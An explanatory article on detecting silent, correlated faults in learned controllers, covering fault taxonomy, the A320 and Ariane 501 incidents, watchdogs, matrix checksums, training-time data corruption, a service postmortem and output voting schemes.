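# Detecting silent, correlated faults in learned controllers before their outputs take effect

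## What is a silent fault in a learned controller?

A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs act on a physical or digital system, such as a neural network that brakes a car, moves a robot arm, routes network traffic or restarts servers in a cloud service. Some faults are obvious, such as when the program crashes or the answer comes too late, and simple equipment can catch them. A silent fault is harder to deal with because the model produces a wrong output while every program keeps running and no error message appears. The machinery downstream then carries out the command as usual.

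Safety engineers typically guard against unreliable parts by installing several and comparing their outputs. This works well as long as the parts fail independently. That is doubtful for trained models, because copies of a model have the same learned parameters, and even models from different teams often learn from similar data. Several models may therefore give the same wrong output at the same moment, in which case comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

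### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the surroundings, a computer turns the measurements into a decision and sends it out as a command, and the command affects the surroundings, which the sensors measure in the next round.

In this example, a car has one forward camera and one model. Ten times a second, the model reads the latest image and outputs one number, the car's target acceleration in metres per second squared. A positive number presses the accelerator and a negative number applies the brake. The permitted range is −8 (an emergency stop) to +3. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car travels two metres between images.

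Real driving software usually has more stages. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes five: sensing, perception (what is around the vehicle), localization (where the vehicle is), planning, and control, which smooths the commands and sends them to the vehicle's electronics. A learned model can perform one of these stages or, as in the example car, nearly all of them.

The effect of a fault depends on where in the chain it occurs. Wan and colleagues flipped bits in the processor while it ran Autoware, an open-source driving package, and measured what share of the final output changed. The shares were 20.3%, 70.8% and 80.2% for three small programs near the end of the chain. They were lower for the early stages, which process large amounts of image data and tolerate a stray wrong value much better. A model that maps images directly to pedal commands lacks the intermediate results, such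 as a list of detected vehicles or a planned path, that an engineer could otherwise check.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, mostly using the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the output.

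Suppose a particle of radiation flips one bit in the memory that holds the car model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The bit flip is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. If that weight hardly matters for the current image, the error has no effect. If it matters a lot, the model may fail by putting out +2 where −6 was right. The car has not failed yet because, as Avižienis and colleagues explain, a component can fail while the error is still internal to the larger system. Any technique for stopping a wrong output in time has to work between the model's failure and the car's, which in this example are a fraction of a second apart.

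*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training large language models, lists three possible outcomes when a hardware fault reaches the software: a correct output, silent data corruption, or a crash or hang. Users notice only a crash or hang. Silent data corruption, a wrong value that the hardware produces without flagging it, is one of several causes of silent faults. Wan and colleagues consider it worse than a crash for a vehicle, because a restart fixes a crash, while a corrupted value can turn a braking command into an accelerating one.

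A controller with a silent fault keeps sending commands on time and in the right format, but the commands are wrong. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled content failure. They, like others in the older literature, use "silent" for something close to the opposite: a silent failure means that no output arrives at all, and a "fail-silent" unit is one that stops when it is faulty. Engineers want fail-silent units because the missing messages reveal the fault and a backup can take over.

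"Wrong" is also hard to define. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is supposed to do, which its written specification may describe badly, and they note that people sometimes recognise a failure only from its consequences. This is an exception for conventional software but normal for the example car, because nobody has written down the right acceleration for every possible camera image.

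### The protective parts

Replicas are units that do the same job in parallel. Identical replicas are called copies, and replicas built differently are called versions. The example car could carry three computers that all run the same model (copies) or three that each run a separately trained model (versions).

A voter compares the outputs of the replicas and chooses one, blends them or rejects them. Given −6, −6 and +2, a majority voter passes on −6. This three-channel arrangement is called triple modular redundancy. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) uses it to illustrate the main protection aircraft electronics have against stray bit flips.

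A watchdog is a separate timer or checker that acts when the program it monitors does not respond on time or answers a test wrongly. In the car, it might restart the computer after 300 milliseconds without a command. It does not check whether the commands make sense.

A monitor judges the controller's output or behaviour and can block or replace it. Engineers rate a monitor by its coverage, the share of the controller's dangerous failures that it detects and averts. A monitor can also raise a false alarm, which in a car could mean hard braking on an empty motorway.

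To judge an output, a monitor often needs a reference state, which is an expected or permitted state that comes from a source other than the controller. For example, a radar reading of an obstacle ten metres ahead would let the monitor reject a command to accelerate towards it. If the controller's own model computed the reference from the same camera image it used to choose the command, the reference would repeat the model's mistake.

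The fallback is the simpler action or controller that takes over after a rejection. A car can often fall back on braking gently in its lane, but an aircraft or a rocket cannot stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

### Four sources

Replicas help most when they have failure independence, meaning that one replica's failure on an input does not change the chance that another fails on it. The danger is common-cause failure, in which several replicas fail from one shared cause. Its likelihood depends heavily on the source of the fault.

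Avižienis and colleagues sort faults into three overlapping groups: physical faults in hardware, development faults, and interaction faults that come from outside during use. For a learned controller, it makes sense to split development faults in two, because a programmer's mistake and a badly learned weight need different checks. This gives four sources: hardware corruption, faults in the software that runs the model, bad input shared by all replicas, and errors learned in training.

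### Hardware corruption, and the A320

Radiation, heat or a marginal chip can change a value in a computer. Error-correcting memory repairs many such changes, though Daniels points out that it does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. Identical computers normally do not share this kind of fault, so if a particle hits one of three, the other two can outvote it.

However, a burst of electromagnetic radiation can disturb several components at once, as Avižienis and colleagues note, and a design defect in a processor is present in every chip of that type. If the weights file is corrupted before an engineer installs it on the three computers, all three also load the same wrong number.

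An incident on a conventional aircraft shows how hardware and software can combine to cause a fault. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's account on the research site NTSB Reports (2025). BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switchover of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

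Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, attributes this vulnerability to a software update. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) requires airlines to replace or modify each affected computer, because in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change.

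New software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation because software provides part of the protection against it. Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, where the developers kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. He suspects that the new A320 software added a function that lacked this sort of protection and that the other channels did not cross-check, though he says this is a guess.

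The official explanation is provisional too. EASA's directive of July 2026 still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, and NTSB Reports lists the investigation as ongoing. It is also unclear whether the fault was silent throughout. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's service report, which includes a pitch fault message for the second ELAC without a timestamp.

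If Airbus is right about the cause, the bit flip was a chance event in one computer, but every computer running that software had the weakness that let the flip do harm. Two of these computers would fail together only if radiation hit a vulnerable spot in both, which is unlikely at any given moment, though a solar storm raises the odds for all of them at once.

### Faults in the surrounding software, and Ariane 501

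A model relies on other programs to decode and resize the camera image, carry out the arithmetic and turn the result into a command. One of them might swap the red and blue channels, deliver an old image or get a unit conversion wrong. The command could then be wrong even though the model's computation looked normal. If the input alone triggers a software fault, identical copies that receive that input will all have the fault. They may not fail together if the fault depends on the history of one machine, as with a slow memory leak or rounding errors that build up over days.

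The classic example is the first Ariane 5, which broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, reconstructs what happened. The rocket had two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, to measure its attitude and motion. They operated in parallel with identical hardware and software. Both were still running an alignment routine from Ariane 4 that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal velocity in early flight than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded this limit and the software raised an exception. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this and protected four, but they left this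 one unprotected because they wrongly reasoned that its value would stay within limits.

The standby unit stopped first. The active unit stopped one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later for the same reason, so the on-board computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit's last transmissions contained a diagnostic bit pattern, which the computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

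Both units detected the exception and declared a failure, so the original fault was not strictly silent. Detection did not help because the response depended on the other unit being healthy. Lions traces this to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down the faulty unit and switching to the other is reasonable. Because the two units shared a design error, the same rule shut down both even though their hardware was working. One remedy listed in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, is that a unit should no longer shut down its processor when it detects a fault.

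### Shared bad input

The three computers in the example car all use the same camera. If mud covers the lens or low sun washes out the picture, all three receive the same useless image. A frozen camera is worse because it keeps sending a sharp, believable image of the road as it was five seconds ago, when it was empty.

Identical copies share this source completely, and separately built versions share much of it, since no model can detect a pedestrian who is missing from the image. Extra cameras help with the mud but do little about fog. Ariane 501 is another example, at a later step in the chain. The diagnostic pattern was bad input to the flight program. The rocket had two on-board computers, but the second, running the same program on the same data, would have ordered the same nozzle movement.

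### Trained-in error

In the last case, the hardware and software work and the image is clear, but the learned weights still produce a wrong output. The training data may have included very few trailers lying across a road at dusk, so the model outputs +2, as it would for open road. A checksum on the weights passes because they are exactly the weights that training produced.

Identical copies always share a trained-in error. Given the same image, the same weights produce the same output apart from tiny rounding differences, so the voter receives +2, +2 and +2 and passes on the mistake. Every other car with that model would make the same mistake. Whether separately trained versions would also make it depends on how much their training had in common.

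It can be hard to tell whether an error came from bad input or from training. A workable test is to ask what an attentive driver would have done with only the same images. The error came from training if the driver would have braked, and from the input if the images gave the driver no way to know that braking was needed.

All four sources look the same to the passengers, because the car speeds up when it should brake. Engineers can often tell them apart afterwards by replaying the recorded image. If a healthy computer with the same software and weights gives the correct −6, the fault was probably in the hardware, or in software that fails only under certain timing. If −6 appears only when they run the weights under independently written software, the original software is suspect. If −6 appears only when they use a clean image of the same scene, the camera was at fault. If the answer is still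 +2 after all these tests, the fault is in the weights.

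## What can watchdogs and self-checks catch?

Replaying a recorded image can identify a fault afterwards, but the example car sends its next command a tenth of a second later. Engineers therefore build in checks that run while the controller is operating. The weakest is a timer that detects only missing messages, and the most thorough is a checksum on the model's individual multiplications.

### Timers and heartbeats

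The simplest watchdog is a timer that acts unless the monitored program keeps resetting it with a short signal called a heartbeat. AUTOSAR, a partnership of car makers and suppliers that writes software standards, lists refinements in its *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025). A timeout watchdog must receive a specific value before a deadline. A window watchdog also rejects a value that arrives too early, which might happen if the program skipped part of its work.

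The standard also specifies supervision of checkpoints, which are marked places in the program. Software can count how often the program reaches a checkpoint, measure the time between two checkpoints, or check their order. In the car, the checkpoints could be "image received", "model finished" and "command sent". If a bug made the program send a command without running the model, the order would be wrong even if the command was on time.

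Tanaka, Uezono and colleagues (2025), in *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models*, built circuits that compare the sequence of events inside a chip with the sequences that occur in correct operation. Across four chip designs, the circuits caught 48% to 100% of the failures that the researchers caused by disturbing control registers and control inputs.

A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is still running, but this is useful because hardware faults often end in a crash. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the instructions of a graphics processor (GPU) while it ran six small language models. A single flip led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. For most of the bit positions they tested, a single flip crashed the program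 in roughly 10% to 33% of runs but silently changed the output in only about 1% or less. A watchdog timer would catch the crashes but miss the silent changes. It would also miss a frozen camera, because the program would still process each old image on schedule.

### Questions with a known answer

A processor can send heartbeats on time and still miscalculate. A question-answer watchdog, which AUTOSAR also includes, tests for this. A separate chip sends a number, and the main processor must apply an agreed calculation to it and return the result in time. Suppose the calculation multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. The right answer for 7 is then 6. A processor with a broken multiplier will probably return something else, and a program that repeats its last answer will fail when the question changes.

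Engine controllers combine such a watchdog with other checks in a three-level concept called E-GAS. In Texas Instruments' documentation for one of its microcontroller families, level 1 computes the main function, level 2 checks the result using selected parameters, and level 3 is an external element that monitors the other two. The external element helps because a faulty processor might also check its own results incorrectly.

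A correct answer gives little evidence about parts of the computer that weren't used to calculate it. In the car, the main processor might answer every question correctly while the GPU that runs the model has a defect. De Florio (2016) makes the general point in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols* that tolerating faults in one layer of a computer system does not protect against faults from another layer.

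### A test input for the live model

A more relevant test uses the model itself as the calculation. Engineers store a test image and the output a healthy computer gives for it, say −6. Between two camera images, the car runs the stored image through the same GPU, program and weights in memory that it uses for driving. Any other output reveals a fault. Tanaka and colleagues mention earlier work that ran such tests while image-recognition chips were idle, so they did not slow normal processing.

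Comparing outputs works best when healthy computers agree exactly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) describes how a cloud provider screens its servers this way. Each server does a small language-model training run, and the provider compares the outputs with precomputed values. Because the order of operations is fixed, any difference indicates silent data corruption.

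The researchers obtained 15 servers that had failed the provider's tests and compared them with 15 healthy ones. The healthy servers all produced the same results. On the worst faulty server, almost 3% of the values in one part of the model were wrong on average, but three faulty servers made no errors when the researchers compared the model's main building blocks one by one. On some of the others, errors came in bursts, and most of the run had none. Some servers had passed the provider's checks at first and began to fail only after use.

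A passed test therefore shows only that the controller handled one input correctly at one moment. A particle can flip a bit just afterwards, and a daytime test image will not reveal a corrupted weight that matters only in night scenes. The stored image also bypasses the camera, so the test cannot detect mud on the lens.

### Limits on outputs and activations

Limits have the advantage of applying to every real output. The car's monitor can reject any acceleration outside the permitted range, −8 to +3. It would stop a command of +40 but let through +2 when −6 was right. A limit on how fast the command may change would catch some errors within the range, but it can't be very tight, because an emergency calls for a sudden change.

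Engineers can also set limits on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They record each layer's usual range, and the check raises an alarm when a value falls far outside it or is not a valid number. How useful the check is depends on whether corruption produces such values.

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. The simulations covered 63 small test programs, took over three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing about 600 million wrong values. Only 1.01% of those values were infinite or "not a number", which software can spot most easily. About half (50.68%) had become zero, and the remaining 48.31% were ordinary but wrong numbers. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the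 bit-flip cases, although many studies simulate faults by flipping one bit at a time.

Range limits are particularly bad at catching a faulty zero, because zero is usually a normal value. In the car, it would mean neither braking nor accelerating.

The faults that limits can catch are often the most harmful ones, so limits may be more useful than these results suggest. Chai and colleagues found that silent errors were most common when they flipped bit 30, the top exponent bit in a 32-bit number, which silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs on GPT2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷, which any sensible limit would catch. Tung and colleagues found that faults affected exponent bits least often, so limits probably prevent a larger share of the damage than of the faults. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one simulated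 permanent defects and the other brief disturbances.

A learned check can use finer patterns than a range check. In *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), a small extra network reads the scores an image classifier gives to all possible classes. When a classifier with intact weights recognises a handwritten 7, it usually gives the 6 a very low score. If the 6 also scores high, a weight may be corrupted. The extra network detected single errors in the weights with over 90% accuracy on five combinations of classifier and image dataset.

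### Checksums on matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying matrices of weights by lists of inputs. Algorithm-based fault tolerance checks these products with a little extra arithmetic. Take a layer with the weights [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and the inputs (5, 6). The outputs are

- 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17
- 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

To check the outputs, the computer adds up each column of the weight matrix, which gives (4, 6). It then multiplies these sums by the same inputs and adds the products: 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. This must equal the sum of the outputs, 17 + 39 = 56. The rule holds for a matrix of any size because adding the rows before or after the multiplication gives the same result.

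Suppose a bit flips in the product 4 × 6, so that 24 (binary 11000) becomes 16 (10000). The second output falls from 39 to 31. The outputs then add up to 48 instead of 56, so the check detects the error. A range limit would probably have accepted 31.

A checksum can miss corrupted weights. If the weight 4 (binary 100) turns into 6 (110) before the computer takes the column sums, the outputs are 17 and 51, which add up to 68. The column sums are now (4, 8), and 4 × 5 + 8 × 6 is also 68. The check passes because the computer multiplied the corrupted matrix correctly. Cano-Páez and colleagues therefore consider checksum methods unsuitable against errors in stored weights.

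The developer can avoid this problem in a finished controller, whose weights no longer change, by computing the column sums once and storing them separately. The stored sums (4, 6) still give 56, which does not match 68, so the check catches the corrupted weight. It will not catch corruption that happened before the developer computed the sums.

The check also passes when the inputs are wrong. If an earlier fault changes them from (5, 6) to (5, 0), both sides of the check come to 20. Two errors can also cancel out, such as when one output is 8 too high and another is 8 too low. Real networks use rounded numbers, so the check needs a tolerance and can miss errors smaller than that.

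Checksums also leave parts of the model unchecked. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, write that checksums suit linear operations such as matrix products, but that a suitable invariant for non-linear steps is difficult or impossible to define. They add that Ma and colleagues had little success with matrix checksums on their faulty servers, which suggests that the defects lay outside the multiplication units. Error-correcting memory does not cover errors that arise during a calculation. Even for stored data, the common type corrects one wrong bit and detects two, but can miss three or more.

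### Faults during training

A hardware fault during operation spoils one output, or a series of outputs if the wrong value stays in memory. A hardware fault in one server during training can spoil an update to the weights, and the damage may remain in the finished model as a trained-in error. The developer then installs those weights in every car.

Such damage is hard to notice. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on the faulty servers ended up with different weights from models trained on healthy servers, even though their training loss (the error measure that training reduces) was similar. The corruption changed the gradient, which determines the next weight update, by at most about 5% of its size in any step.

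In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined several protections and measured how many faults these detected. They trained two small language models on six GPUs and repeatedly flipped four random bits in each of 10, 1,000 or 100,000 intermediate values. One check compares two computations of the same part of the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word influences the others. Another measures how much each monitored layer amplifies its signal and compares the result across the GPUs, which all hold the same weights. After an alarm, the system discards the training step and repeats it.

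The share of faults in the forward pass (the computation from input to output) that raised an alarm depended strongly on their size:

| Corrupted values per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.42% | 40.94% |
| 1,000 | 83.87% | 69.23% |
| 100,000 | 86.35% | 78.41% |
| All sizes together | 71.22% | 62.86% |

Double computation caught every fault in the part it covered. That part needs double computation because errors there barely changed the size of later activations but did the most lasting damage to training. The method assumes that faults are brief, and a permanent defect could produce the same wrong result twice. Most of the missed faults were in other attention steps and in outputs where only the amplification check could catch them.

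False alarms were rare, at one in 1,628 fault-free steps, but keeping them rare meant missing some faults. At the lowest threshold the researchers tried on Llama, the amplification check caught all 96 test faults but raised an alarm on 33 of 200 clean steps. At the threshold they chose, it caught 58 of the faults and raised no alarms on those clean steps.

These rates are more tolerable in training than in driving. A false alarm in training means repeating one step. If the car makes ten decisions a second, one false alarm in 1,628 would interrupt it about every three minutes. Missed faults also matter less in training, where later steps can repair some of the damage. Xia and colleagues further limited the damage by rescaling the gradients so that a bit flip was more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. With all protections on, the final loss stayed within 0.001 of the fault-free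 run's, and training took 1.65% longer on Llama and 6.76% longer on Qwen.

They also tested ATTNChecker, an existing checksum method that protects only the attention mechanism. It slowed training by 7.65% and 36.7% respectively. When each fault corrupted 10 values, the final loss was off by about as much as with no protection.

### Four silent faults in reinforcement learning

Software faults can be as silent as hardware faults. Zhang (2026), in *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, encountered several while training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves from rewards for its answers. One program, the sampler, writes the answers. Another, the learner, uses them to adjust the model's weights and then sends the new weights to the sampler. Both programs use a compact 8-bit number format for most layers to save time.

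In four cases the transfer reported success and the job ended normally, but the sampler was no longer running the learner's model. Zhang compared three checks. The audit compares which layers use the 8-bit format in each program. The self-check sends a random test input through part of the live sampler and compares the result with a more precise calculation. The sentinel checks the sampler's outputs against limits, including a limit on how far its word probabilities diverge from the learner's.

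| Fault in the sampler | Audit | Self-check | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer wrongly converted to 8 bits | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Some layers wrongly left in 16 bits | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Outdated scaling factors after a transfer | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Outdated arrangement of weights after a transfer | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Some entries come from the original runs, some come from later tests on ordinary processors, and others follow from how the check works. The two faults that only one check caught are the best documented, because Zhang measured both detections on the actual hardware.

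The layers were accidentally left in 16 bits because the software matched partial names, so an instruction to exclude a component called "mlp.gate" also excluded "mlp.gate_up_proj". The first half of the audit compared the learner with the configured rule and found that all 28 layers matched. The audit found the fault only when it queried the running sampler, where 56 of 311 parameters were in the wrong format. The divergence between the learner and the sampler was 0.007 to 0.010, well within the normal range, so no divergence threshold could have separated this fault from healthy operation.

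The self-check detected the outdated arrangement of weights, measuring a relative error of 1.739 against an alarm threshold of 0.25 and healthy readings of about 0.03 to 0.05. The sentinel missed it, measuring a divergence of only 0.047 against a limit of 1, when one healthy configuration had reached 0.037. The self-check would still miss corrupted weights, as would a checksum taken after the corruption, because it uses the sampler's current weights for both calculations.

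In another silent failure, the audit ran but its messages never appeared because an unrelated software package had changed the logging settings. Zhang therefore requires each check to report either a result or the reason it could not run. Four faults are too few to estimate coverage, and Zhang has not yet run the planned fault injections on the hardware.

### Three faults in a public service

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three silent software faults that made Claude, the company's language model, give worse answers in August and early September 2025 without stopping the service.

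On 5 August, the system began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

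On 25 August, Anthropic installed a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some program code had obvious syntax errors. The same day, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word, which exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The fault sometimes made a fast search for the most probable words return completely wrong results. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools.

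Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could examine, and the symptoms differed between platforms. User reports led to the investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the first fault began.

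A checksum on matrix products would not have caught the misrouted requests, because the arithmetic could be correct on the wrong server. A test question sent through the public service could have helped only if it was misrouted too. With 0.8% of requests affected and each test routed independently, it would take 87 tests to have an even chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Even a misrouted test might have returned an answer only slightly worse than usual.

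Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the fast word search with an exact one, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. These steps make a repeat less likely, but the evaluations cannot stop a bad answer before it reaches the user.

### Why a trained-in error passes

When the car outputs +2 for a trailer across the road, the command arrives on time, so the watchdog does nothing. The processor also answers the watchdog's questions correctly, +2 is within the permitted range, and the column sums match.

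The stored test image does not help either, unless it happens to show a similar trailer. Even then, if the engineers recorded the model's own output as the expected answer, they stored +2 as correct, so the test would pass. If a person wrote down −6 instead, the test would fail, but it would already fail on a healthy computer before the car was sold. Finding the error this way is ordinary model testing, which covers only the scenes that someone thought to include.

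The extra network of Cano-Páez and colleagues has a similar gap because they trained it only on images that the undamaged classifier got right, which excluded the classifier's own mistakes. All these checks test whether the computer carried out the model's calculation correctly, and +2 is the correct result of that calculation for the trailer.

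## How does output voting work, and which faults does it catch?

Voting needs no stored test image or list of limits, because the voter compares the replicas' outputs with each other. Voting works only if most of the replicas are right and the voter can detect when two outputs agree. Both conditions are harder to meet with learned controllers than with older software.

### Two copies in lockstep

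In lockstep, two processors run the same program on the same input, and a comparator checks that their results match. If one processor computes −6 and the other +2, the mismatch shows that there is a fault but not which processor has it, so the comparator has to block both outputs and hand control to the fallback.

In *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021) suspected that two similar neural networks would not always finish at exactly the same moment, so engineers would have to synchronise them. Their preliminary measurements gave some support for this.

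Suppose two copies of a controller each give a wrong output with probability p, and they fail independently. A wrong command gets through only if both copies make the same mistake, which has a probability of at most p². The pair blocks the command whenever exactly one copy is wrong, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). If p is 1%, at most 0.01% of commands are wrong and undetected, but the pair blocks about 2% of commands. This trade-off suits a robot arm that can stop safely, but not an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

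### Two out of three

With three copies, the voter can pass on the output that at least two of them share. The vote fails if two or three copies are wrong:

- Exactly two are wrong: there are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1 − p), which makes 3p²(1 − p).
- All three are wrong: p³.

If each of three copies is wrong independently with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 1%, the vote fails in 0.03% of cases, about 34 times less often than a single copy. When p is 10%, it fails in 2.8%. At 50%, voting is no better than a single copy, and above that it is worse. The formula slightly overstates the failure rate, because two wrong outputs that differ from each other leave no majority, and the fallback can then take over.

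Multiplying p by p is valid only if the replicas fail independently. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues consider this unlikely in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), and cite a corrected formula. The failure rate becomes 3αp − 2α²p, where α is roughly the share of one replica's failures that another replica also has. If α equals p, this reduces to the original formula. If α is 1, the replicas always fail together and the failure rate is p, the same as for a single replica. The rate is also p at α = 0.5, so voting already has no benefit at that point.

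Wen and colleagues measured an α of 0.37 for three traffic-sign recognition networks with an average error rate of 6.3%. If the networks failed independently, voting would reduce their error rate to 1.1%, but the corrected formula gives 5.3%. The paper's reported reliability of 98.9% for three healthy networks is too high because its equation has one factor of p too many.

The voter can also fail, and every command passes through it. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a layout in which three microcontrollers feed a fourth, where three processor cores each carry out the vote.

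### When do two outputs agree?

The simplest voter requires outputs to be identical to the last digit. Rounding can make healthy copies fail this test. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so two healthy copies of the car's model could output −6.0000 and −6.0001.

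Engineers can fix the order of operations so that copies produce identical numbers, as the cloud provider did for its server tests, but this helps only when the copies run on the same hardware and software. Versions with different weights will almost never produce identical numbers.

A voter can instead accept outputs that lie within a set tolerance of each other. With a tolerance of 0.5, it would treat −6.0 and −6.1 as agreeing and reject +2. Choosing the tolerance takes judgement, because a narrow one causes false alarms and a wide one lets errors through. Agreement can also be ambiguous. If the outputs are −6.0, −5.6 and −5.2, the middle one agrees with both others, but they do not agree with each other.

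*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a voter of this kind for a motorway pilot with three differently built channels. If at least two outputs are similar, the voter passes one of them on. If all three differ, it sends nothing and the car carries out a stop it has already prepared. If two channels have gone silent, the voter passes on the third channel's output unchecked.

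Middle-value selection does not need a tolerance. The voter sorts the three outputs and takes the middle one, so −6.1, −6.0 and +2 give −6.0. An average would give −3.4, because the faulty value pulls it upwards. The middle value is still correct with two faulty outputs if they lie on opposite sides of the correct one. For example, if the correct output is −3 and the faulty ones are −8 and +2, the voter selects −3. However, the voter always produces a value and raises no alarm, even when the three outputs are far apart.

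Small differences matter more when the output is a choice rather than a number. If a model scores "brake" and "continue" almost equally, a rounding difference can make one copy output "brake" and another "continue", even though neither copy is faulty.

### Left or right?

Learned controllers also face situations with more than one right answer. Suppose a fallen branch lies in the road, and the car can pass it safely on either side. One version steers 10 degrees left and another 10 degrees right. Both are correct, but averaging their outputs would steer the car straight into the branch.

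Taking the middle value doesn't solve this if the voter treats steering and acceleration separately. In this example all three versions propose a safe action:

| Version | Steering | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10° left | 0 |
| B | 10° right | 0 |
| C | straight | −8 |
| Middle values | straight | 0 |

The middle values send the car straight on without braking, an action that none of the replicas proposed. The voter therefore has to choose a whole action from one replica, but it is possible that no two replicas agree.

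Drago and colleagues modelled what such disagreements do to a triple-voting system. They assumed that each channel fails once in 100,000 hours on average and that the prepared stop succeeds 85% of the time. When healthy channels disagreed once in 10,000 hours, triple voting was the least safe and least reliable of the designs they compared, because disagreements alone caused 1.5 failed stops per 100,000 hours, more than the total failure rate of one channel. When healthy channels disagreed only once in 100,000 or a million hours, triple voting kept the car running longer than the other designs. These rates are preliminary estimates, so developers would have to measure the disagreement rate in a real vehicle to know how well voting suits it.

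One remedy is to vote on a short list of named actions. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a model that reads images and text chooses an emergency manoeuvre for a ship from numbered options drawn on a camera image. In the evaluation, the model answers several times, and an option wins only if more than half of the answers choose it. The ship holds position (option 0) if no option wins, the model times out, or it returns an unreadable answer. The answers aren't averaged, so votes to steer left and right can't combine into a middle course that causes a collision. However, all the votes come from one model, so a mistake it makes consistently will win the vote.

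### Primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has a design that checks one proposal instead of comparing several. A primary system proposes an action or an estimate, such as where the lane runs. A guardian system checks whether the proposal is valid but makes none of its own. If the proposal passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows a fallback system, which computes its own proposal in parallel.

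In the fallen branch example, the primary might propose passing on the left. The guardian finds the left side clear, so the car goes left, although the fallback would have gone right.

For a yes-or-no decision, this arrangement is equivalent to a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the system decides whether to brake using a camera as primary, a radar as guardian and a lidar (a laser scanner) as fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they form a majority. If they disagree, the system follows the lidar, whose output necessarily matches one of the other two.

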